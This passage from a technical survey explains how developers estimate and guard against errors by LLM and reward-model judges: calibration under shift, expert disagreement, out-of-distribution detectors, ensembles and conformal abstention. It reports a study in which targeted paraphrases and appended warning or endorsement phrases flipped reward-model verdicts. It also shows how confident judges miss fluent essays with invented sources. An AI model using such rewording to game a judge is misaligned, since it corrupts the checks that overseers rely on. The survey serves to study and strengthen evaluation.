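Afrin and Shihab also asked whether developers could predict a failure from the change in the share of correct answers between tasks. The correlation was only 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero, and it fell to 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers. A judge's calibration can get worse even when the share of correct answers stays the same. For example, suppose a judge gives half of the essays a 100% chance of being good and the other half a 0% chance, and is always right. On a new set of essays, it gives the same probabilities in the same proportions, but they are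 unrelated to quality. Half of the essays are good in both sets, but the average calibration error rises from 0 to 0.5.

Without labels from the new task, the developer could not tell these two situations apart. Afrin and Shihab prove that no method can guarantee good calibration from old labels and unlabelled new data alone, unless it assumes something about how the old and new data are related. Their experiment is less conclusive than the proof because each task had only 40 items and 12 of the 13 judges were small open models. Automatic rules also supplied the correct answers, so summarising was the only task much like essay grading.

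### When the experts disagree

All of these methods treat the human labels as correct. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or have a procedure for settling disagreements. If neither is true, the correction estimates how often those particular raters would pass the answers.

Disagreement between experts also limits how well any judge can appear to do. Suppose each expert matches the considered verdict 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent. Two experts then agree with each other on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of pass-or-fail decisions, and even a perfect judge would agree with one expert on only 90%. A judge that agrees with an expert 85% of the time would therefore have to match the considered verdict about 94% of the time.

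The equivalent ceiling for grades is the square root of the correlation between two markers, if their errors are independent and equally large. In the UK psychology degrees mentioned earlier, that correlation ranged from 0.47 to 0.93 across units, so a perfect judge's correlation with a single marker would be about 0.69 in the lowest unit and 0.96 in the highest. A result of 0.65 would therefore be excellent in the lowest unit but poor in the highest. Averaging two markers' grades would raise the lower ceiling to about 0.80.

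A report on a judge should give the agreement between experts beside the agreement between judge and expert, measured on the same cases and in the same way. It matters whether the judge is compared with one expert or a panel, because a panel's verdict is more consistent. The agreement between experts sets a ceiling only on how consistently the judge can agree with them. If the experts share a bias, they will agree with one another more often than their accuracy justifies, and a judge that has learned the same bias will come close to that ceiling.

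Sometimes experts would still disagree after a long discussion, so there is no agreed verdict to compare the judge's with. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) compares the whole distribution of human ratings with the distribution of the judge's ratings. If six out of ten examiners would pass an essay, a judge that gives it a 60% chance of passing describes their opinions better than one that gives it a 100% chance. This method needs several human ratings per essay, so the same budget covers fewer essays.

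### Choosing which cases to label

A random sample is the simplest way to estimate a judge's overall error, but it can easily miss rare failures. If 200 sampled cases contain no errors of a particular kind, the true rate of that error could still be about 1.5%.

The developer can instead label more of the cases where failures seem likely, such as very long answers or answers from a new generator. Suppose a school has 10,000 essays, of which 500 come from an online course whose pupils write in an unfamiliar style. A random sample of 200 would contain about ten of those 500. If the school labels 100 essays from each group, it might find that the judge is wrong on 30 of the online essays and 4 of the others. The overall error rate is then

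0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.04 = 5.3%

Without the weights, the school would report 34 errors in 200 essays, or 17%. Oversampling the online essays makes the overall estimate slightly less precise than a random sample of the same size would, but it cuts the standard error for those essays from about 14 percentage points to 5.

Chen and colleagues give a general version of this weighting, in which the developer divides each human correction by the probability of choosing that case for labelling. The developer must therefore record those probabilities, and every case must have some chance of selection. If the school never labels short essays because they seem easy, no weighting can reveal how the judge treats them. User complaints have a similar limitation, because nobody knows the probability that a wrong verdict leads to a complaint. Complaints can reveal a kind of failure the developer had not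 thought to sample for, but the developer would then need to label a new sample to estimate how common it is.

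## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and withholding judgement

A developer can use a labelled sample to estimate how often a judge is wrong, but not to tell which of its future verdicts to distrust. Ideally, the system would flag each doubtful case and pass it to a person. Most of the signals proposed for this come from the judge itself, so they need few or no new labels. However, they may miss a misleading input if the judge processes it much like an ordinary one.

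### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong verdicts

A model may be reliable on some inputs unlike its training data and unreliable on some that resemble it. Clymer and colleagues took a reward model trained on Python problems and tested it on history questions. It judged most of them correctly, but a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would have flagged every one. An essay by one of the school's own pupils closely resembles the training data, but if it falls on the border between a pass and a fail, the judge may easily get it wrong.

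Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that some popular detectors confuse unfamiliar inputs with inputs the model is unsure how to label, and others confuse them with inputs that produce unusual internal signals. A classifier trained only on cars and trucks may confidently label a dog as a truck if the dog happens to share the features that separate trucks from cars, because training gave the classifier no reason to learn what distinguishes dogs from vehicles.

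Researchers have tended to test error detection and the detection of unfamiliar inputs separately. According to *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), work on detecting misclassified images has its own benchmarks and assumes that the test images come from the training distribution. A good result on those benchmarks doesn't show that a detector will work on images from a different distribution.

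A school mostly wants to know whether a grade is wrong. It still needs to know whether the essays have changed, because an error rate measured on last year's essays may not apply to this year's.

### Confidence and energy

The simplest signal is the maximum softmax probability, the largest probability that a classifier gives to any class. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) found that it tends to be higher for correctly classified examples than for misclassified or out-of-distribution ones, and proposed using it to detect both. For a reward model comparing two responses, this signal is the predicted probability that people prefer the higher-scoring response.

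Using a probability close to 0.5 as a sign of unfamiliar input assumes that the model becomes less sure on such inputs. A model that reverts towards the average answer would become less sure, but one that extrapolates in a straight line can become more sure. This signal also flags pairs of familiar essays of equal quality, because their probability is close to 0.5 too.

Softmax discards the overall size of the logits, and the energy score uses it:

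energy = −log(e^(f_1) + … + e^(f_K))

Logits of 4 and 0 give the same probabilities as logits of 1 and −3, with 0.98 for the first class, but their energies are −4.0 and −1.0. A higher energy suggests an unfamiliar input, on the assumption that training raises the logits only for inputs that resemble the training data. If the logits keep growing linearly as inputs move away from that data, an input far outside it will have a very low energy and look extremely familiar.

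Energy is also harder to use with reward models, because their training depends only on the differences between scores. Adding 3 to the score of every response to one prompt would not change any prediction, but it would lower the energy for that prompt by 3. Energy also rises when both responses are poor. Two good essays with scores of 2.0 and 0.5 have an energy of −2.2, and two weak ones with scores of −2 and −3 have an energy of 1.7, even if all four came from the same class of pupils.

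### Distance from the training data

Other detectors look at the signals inside the network. The Mahalanobis distance compares a new input's signals, h, with the average signals μ_c for each class c in the training data:

distance² = the smallest value over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how widely each signal varies and how the signals vary together. With a single signal, the formula gives the square of how many standard deviations the value is from the average. If the signal averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, a value of 16 is three standard deviations away, so the squared distance is 9.

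The method assumes that the network's signals for each class follow a normal distribution, as Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*. It also assumes that these signals differ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues trained an image network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then used the distance to detect pictures of dogs. The AUC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the signals for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats.

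Even when the network computes useful features, the detector has no way to select them. In larger image networks, keeping only the feature directions that were most informative for a particular unfamiliar dataset raised the AUC by more than 10 points on average. However, finding those directions required examples of the unfamiliar data, and the directions that worked best for one dataset made others harder to detect.

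An essay scorer can learn to reward structure and clean grammar without representing whether a quotation is genuine. In that case, two essays that differ only in whether a quotation is genuine would produce almost the same internal signals, and no measure of distance between those signals could reliably tell the essays apart.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) detects atypical responses without the bell-shaped assumption. A second network learns to predict the reward model's internal signals on responses sampled from the generator, and a large prediction error marks a response as atypical. The method then lowers that response's reward before best-of-n selection. It needs prompts but no human labels. The sampled responses stand in for the reward model's training data. If the generator is much newer than the reward model, the second network would learn to predict well on the generator's style,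 and responses in that style would count as typical even though the reward model was never trained on them.

### Disagreement between models

Copies of a model that do equally well on familiar data can give different answers elsewhere, so a developer can train several and use their disagreement as a warning. If M reward models give an input the scores r_1 to r_M, with an average of r̄, the usual measure is their standard deviation:

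u = √[(1/M) × Σ (r_m − r̄)²]

Each reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so it is safer to compare models by the difference between their scores for two responses than by their raw scores.

*RewardUQ* (2026) describes reward models that output a score r and an uncertainty u, which are combined into bounds of r ± β × u. A larger β makes the bounds wider and more cautious. Suppose β is 1, one response scores 3 with an uncertainty of 1.5, and another scores 2 with an uncertainty of 0.2. The lower bounds are 1.5 and 1.8, so a cautious developer would choose the second response.

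Disagreement between models is useful only if they make different mistakes, and judges often make the same ones. Disagreement can also decrease on unfamiliar inputs. If every model reverts to the same average answer, the models will agree closely even though that answer has little to do with the input. Li and colleagues argue that ensembles do not remove the basic mismatch, because all the members were trained to separate the familiar classes.

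### Repeated and reordered prompts

The same idea takes fewer resources to apply with an LLM judge. A developer can ask it the same question ten times, or reword the instructions, and count how often the verdict changes. This assumes that a judge is inconsistent where it is likely to be wrong. Repeating an identical prompt measures only the randomness in how the model picks its words, so it is no use if the developer has switched that randomness off. Rewording is a stronger test, but it won't detect an error the judge makes every time, such as mistaking fluency for accuracy.

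*Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) lists three common signals for LLM judges: the probabilities of the output words, the confidence the judge states in text, and consistency across repeated answers. It notes that these methods are often biased, unstable or overconfident, or need a lot of computation.

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, use the order of the responses. The judge compares responses A and B in both orders, and p̄ is the average probability that it gives to A. The uncertainty is the entropy

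s = −[p̄ × log p̄ + (1 − p̄) × log(1 − p̄)]

which is highest, at 0.69, when p̄ is 0.5. If the judge gives A a probability of 0.95 when A comes first and 0.91 when A comes second, the average is 0.93 and s is 0.25. If the second probability is 0.15, the average is 0.55 and s is 0.69. The judge looked equally confident in the first order in both cases.

They compared this signal with others on human preferences from three benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-7B, one of the judges, stated confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones no better than chance, with AUCs of 0.48 to 0.50. The probability of its chosen verdict had higher AUCs, 0.66 to 0.73. Yet stated confidence had the lower calibration error, about 0.13 to 0.15 compared with 0.21 to 0.24. A developer who chose between the two signals by calibration error would therefore have picked stated confidence, which was useless for deciding which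 verdicts to check. The two-order entropy did best in most comparisons.

### A reward model on translated and scrambled text

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models Under Distribution Shift*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of both questions on a reward model. They used the OpenAssistant project's version of DeBERTa, a small transformer. The model had to pick the better of two summaries, with the text to summarise as the prompt. They machine-translated the prompts, the summaries or both from English into French, German and Spanish, and used the energy score to detect the change. The table shows averages over the three languages.

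| Prompt | Summaries | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | AUC of the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% | – |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% | 0.63 |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% | 0.73 |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% | 0.77 |

Translating the summaries lowered accuracy by about 7 points, while translating the prompts lowered it by only 2. If the model was overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence was its accuracy plus its calibration error. Under that assumption, average confidence was about 87% on the English pairs and 86% with translated summaries, so it hardly changed even though accuracy fell. With translated prompts, it fell to about 81%, a larger drop than in accuracy, which explains why calibration improved.

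The researchers then varied the size of the shift by inserting, deleting or replacing words at random. As they scrambled the summaries more heavily, accuracy at first fell faster than confidence, and calibration got worse. With severe scrambling, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on the original text. But a judge can be well calibrated without being useful, since one that guesses and reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated. LeVine and colleagues also warn that people's original preferences may no longer apply once the text is nonsense.

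Translation had about the same effect as changing 15% of the words, which is within the range where the model was most misleading. Moderately unfamiliar summaries were more dangerous than very unfamiliar ones because the model's confidence was less useful as a warning.

Scrambling the prompts had much less effect, and even completely random prompts lowered accuracy less than the researchers expected. Whether a summary is faithful depends on the text it summarises, so the model was probably judging largely by the summary alone.

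The detector was unreliable on individual inputs. When its threshold was set to classify 95% of either the familiar or the unfamiliar inputs correctly, it misclassified 60% to 72% of the other group. It did better on heavily scrambled text, and it outperformed the maximum softmax probability on scrambled text. These results come from one small model and one task, and a detector that can identify French might not detect a change in the quality of argument.

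A weak detector can still be useful on a whole batch. If the energy scores of familiar and translated pairs follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.73 means their averages are about 0.87 standard deviations apart. The average over 100 translated pairs would then be more than eight standard errors from the average for familiar pairs. But if only one pair in twenty were translated, the batch average would shift by about 0.04 standard deviations, and the developer would need more than 2,000 pairs for that shift to reach two standard errors.

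### Verdicts that flip after rewording

A reward model's judgement can also be fragile on text that looks ordinary. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tested four reward models on pairs of responses in which people preferred one, including pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness data. The researchers took pairs that a model had judged correctly and tried to reverse its judgement without changing the substance of either response.

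To paraphrase a response, they found the five positions in the text that affected the score most and had GPT-4o rewrite the words there. They repeated this up to 15 times, stopping when the verdict flipped. In a second test, they added a warning to the end of the better response and an endorsement to the end of the worse one, trying up to five pairs of phrases. The figures below are for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B on the harmlessness data.

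| Change | Correct verdicts flipped | Detection from ordinary signals | Detection from sparse features | Sparse features, new version of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 41.0% | 50.9% | 94.6% | 72.5% |
| Added phrases | 36.0% | 68.9% | 93.9% | 83.1% |

The flip rates come from rewording chosen to cause a flip, so ordinary rewording would flip far fewer verdicts. The rates are more relevant to best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning, which also search for text that scores well. The paper assumes that people's preferences would survive the changes. This is plausible for most synonyms but less so for the added phrases, since a reader might reasonably distrust an answer that includes a warning about its own accuracy.

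To detect the flips, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that converts a model's internal signals h into a long list of features z, most of which are zero for any given text, and then tries to rebuild h from the list:

z = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d z + b_d

loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ × Σ |z_j|

The first part of the loss penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. In the original signals, each number usually mixes several properties of the text. The sparse list is meant to give each property its own feature. The researchers used a variant of this design with 16,384 features. For each pair, they calculated how much every feature differed between the two responses, and trained a small classifier to recognise pairs whose verdict had been flipped.

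The classifier was far more accurate with the sparse features than with the ordinary signals, from which it could barely detect paraphrases. But its accuracy on paraphrases fell from 94.6% to 72.5% when Claude wrote them instead of GPT-4o. The AUC fell less, from 0.988 to 0.896, so a badly placed cut-off accounts for part of the drop in accuracy.

The classifier may partly have learned to recognise GPT-4o's rewriting. The researchers compared original pairs with rewritten pairs whose verdict had flipped, but left out rewritten pairs whose verdict had stayed the same. A detector of rewriting would do well on that comparison, but it would raise many false alarms on responses that GPT-4o wrote from scratch. The method also doesn't address ordinary mistakes, because the researchers excluded the 38% of original harmlessness pairs on which the Skywork model disagreed with the human preference.

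Of the score corrections based on the sparse features, the one that performed best overall restored 81.3% of the verdicts flipped by added phrases, but only 20.5% of those flipped by paraphrase. Detecting an unreliable verdict seems easier than correcting it, at least for paraphrases.

### Risk and coverage

A system that can't correct a doubtful verdict can abstain and leave the case to a person. Its coverage is the share of cases on which it gives a verdict, and its risk is the share of those verdicts that are wrong. In the following invented example, a judge has graded 1,000 essays as pass or fail, and teachers have checked every verdict.

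| Accept if confidence is at least | Verdicts accepted | Coverage | Wrong | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 300 | 30% | 9 | 3.0% |
| 0.85 | 600 | 60% | 45 | 7.5% |
| 0.70 | 800 | 80% | 95 | 11.9% |
| 0.50 | 1,000 | 100% | 180 | 18.0% |

At a threshold of 0.85, the school cuts its risk by more than half, but teachers have to grade 400 essays. These essays are harder than average (the judge was wrong on 135 of them), so the teachers may disagree about them too. If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, the risk would stay at 18% at every threshold, and abstaining would only add work.

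The school could pick the threshold from this table, but it would have no guarantee that the threshold holds for the next 1,000 essays. Conformal methods provide such a guarantee, under an assumption about how the new cases relate to the old.

### Conformal guarantees

The simplest conformal method puts an interval around a grade. Suppose teachers and the judge have graded the same 99 essays. The school lists the 99 gaps between the teacher's grade and the judge's from smallest to largest and takes the 90th, which might be 1.2 points. It then reports each new grade as the judge's grade plus or minus 1.2. If the new essay is exchangeable with the other 99, its gap is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 possible positions in the list. The interval therefore contains the teacher's grade at least 90% of the time, however inaccurate the judge is, though a less accurate judge gets a wider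 interval.

Cases are exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally probable, so only chance separates the new case from the old ones. Random draws from one fixed distribution meet this condition. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) applies intervals that rely on this condition to LLM judges' ratings and uses their width to measure uncertainty. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) addresses choosing the best of several responses. Its system first forms a shortlist that contains people's favourite with high probability, then picks one response only if it can certify the choice. Otherwise it abstains or passes the case on.

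*SCOPE* sets a threshold for abstaining. The developer chooses the highest acceptable risk, α, and picks the largest uncertainty threshold at which the labelled cases satisfy

(number of accepted verdicts that are wrong) − α × (number accepted) ≤ −1

With α at 0.10, accepting 600 verdicts in the table is allowed because 45 − 60 = −15, but accepting 800 is not, because 95 − 80 = 15. The −1 on the right allows for the next verdict being wrong. Tests used 2,000 comparisons per benchmark, half of them to set the threshold. The risk was between 9.7% and 9.9%, and the method accepted up to 2.4 times as many verdicts as simpler approaches.

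Badshah and colleagues state that the guarantee holds for any judge as long as the cases are exchangeable, but it can't hold for every judge. Suppose a judge is wrong 20% of the time and its uncertainty score is noise. There is an 11% chance (0.8^10) that its ten least uncertain verdicts in the labelled set are all correct, and the rule then accepts some new verdicts. 20% of those will be wrong, which is twice the 10% limit. The problem is probably minor in their experiments, which used 1,000 labelled cases and a signal that does separate right verdicts from wrong ones. It matters more with a small labelled set and a signal like stated confidence.

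*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses a stricter rule than *SCOPE*, based on the Clopper–Pearson limit, an upper bound on an error rate calculated from a sample. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 10%, a developer needs at least 29 accepted verdicts without an error, compared with 10 under the rule in *SCOPE*. The system sends uncertain cases to a second mode of evaluation before it abstains, which raises its coverage. Its risk stayed at or below the target in every test. The paper leaves graded and subjective evaluation, which includes most judgement tasks, to future work.

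The guarantees in these papers also assume the human labels are correct. Badshah and colleagues removed ties, which are often the comparisons people find hardest.

### What a shift does to the guarantee

Distribution shift breaks exchangeability. *SCOPE* split each benchmark at random, which made the new cases exchangeable with the old ones. Its reported risks therefore don't measure what would happen with a new generator or a new subject.

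If only the mix of inputs has changed, a developer can repair the guarantee by weighting each labelled case:

weight = how common such inputs are now / how common they were in the labelled set

Suppose the school's judge is wrong on 30% of essays from an online course and 4% of the others, and accepts both kinds equally often. If online essays make up 5% of the labelled set, the risk is 5.3%. If they rise to half of the total, each labelled online essay gets a weight of 10 and each of the others about 0.53, and the estimated risk becomes 17%. The school would see that it needs a stricter threshold.

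The weights must be known or estimated well. For text, a developer would usually train a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones and derive the weights from its probabilities. If the classifier separates them perfectly, the old set contains nothing like the new inputs and no weighting can help. Weighting also fails under concept shift, because the old labels then reflect the wrong standard. Even a valid guarantee only limits the average risk over all accepted verdicts, so the risk on the online essays can be much higher.

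### Making abstention the default

Developers can also train a model to be cautious. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict payoffs and made abstaining the default. On four image datasets, these networks earned payoffs similar to those of ordinary classifiers when the images were familiar, and increasingly higher payoffs than the classifiers as the images became less familiar. They came fairly close to a benchmark policy whose abstention threshold the researchers had set using labels for the less familiar images.

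Whether this works for an essay judge depends on how common each verdict is in the training data. Kang and colleagues use rewards of 1 for a right verdict, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so giving a verdict is better than abstaining only if its probability p of being right satisfies p − 4(1 − p) > 0, which means p > 0.8. If half of the training essays passed, the average reward for "pass" is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, and the default is to abstain. If 90% passed, the average reward is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, and the default is to pass every essay. The developer would then need a penalty larger than 9 for a wrong verdict to make abstention the default. The approach also relies on the model reverting to its default on unfamiliar essays, which doesn't always happen, and Kang and colleagues tested abstention only on images.

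Rashid and colleagues instead add a "none of these" class to a classifier. Its logit is a weighted sum of the squares of the network's internal signals, with positive weights, whereas the other logits depend on the signals themselves. Because squares grow faster, the researchers were able to prove that in ReLU networks the extra class gets the highest logit for almost any input scaled up far enough. But many unfamiliar inputs make the internal signals, and therefore their squares, smaller. To detect those inputs, the method depends on the examples of unfamiliar data that the developer includes in training, so the proof doesn't guarantee that it will detect a kind of essay the developer didn't anticipate.

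### A fluent essay that every model overrates

The hardest case for all of these methods is an essay that reads like the best training essays but contains a fault that no judge detects, such as invented sources. Fluent training essays usually earned good grades, so the judge's confidence is high and its logits are large, which makes the energy score low. The Mahalanobis distance is small if the network never learned to represent whether a source exists. Other judges give the same verdict, and rewording or repetition doesn't change it because neither affects the fault.

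A developer could also use a language model to estimate how probable each essay is, and flag the improbable ones. But *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) reports that models of this general type can assign higher probability to unfamiliar data than to their own training data. The language model may well assign a higher probability to a machine-written essay with invented sources than to a pupil's honest but clumsy one.

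Abstention can make matters worse in this case by giving false assurance. Suppose the judge in the risk and coverage table, with a threshold of 0.85, grades another 1,000 essays. Of these, 100 are fluent but contain invented sources and should fail, and the judge passes all of them with 97% confidence. It treats the other 900 as before, accepting 540 verdicts with about 40 errors. In total it accepts 640 verdicts, of which about 140 are wrong. Risk rises from 7.5% to 22%, while coverage rises from 60% to 64%, so the teachers have fewer essays to grade.

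A second stage of evaluation won't catch the judge's confident errors if only uncertain cases reach it. The school would also have to look up the sources in essays the judge passed confidently, though it couldn't feasibly check those essays for every fault a good reader would notice. It can also send teachers a random share of the accepted verdicts, whatever the judge's confidence. If 22% of those verdicts are wrong, teachers who check the sources themselves would find about 11 errors in a random 50, where the school expected about 4.
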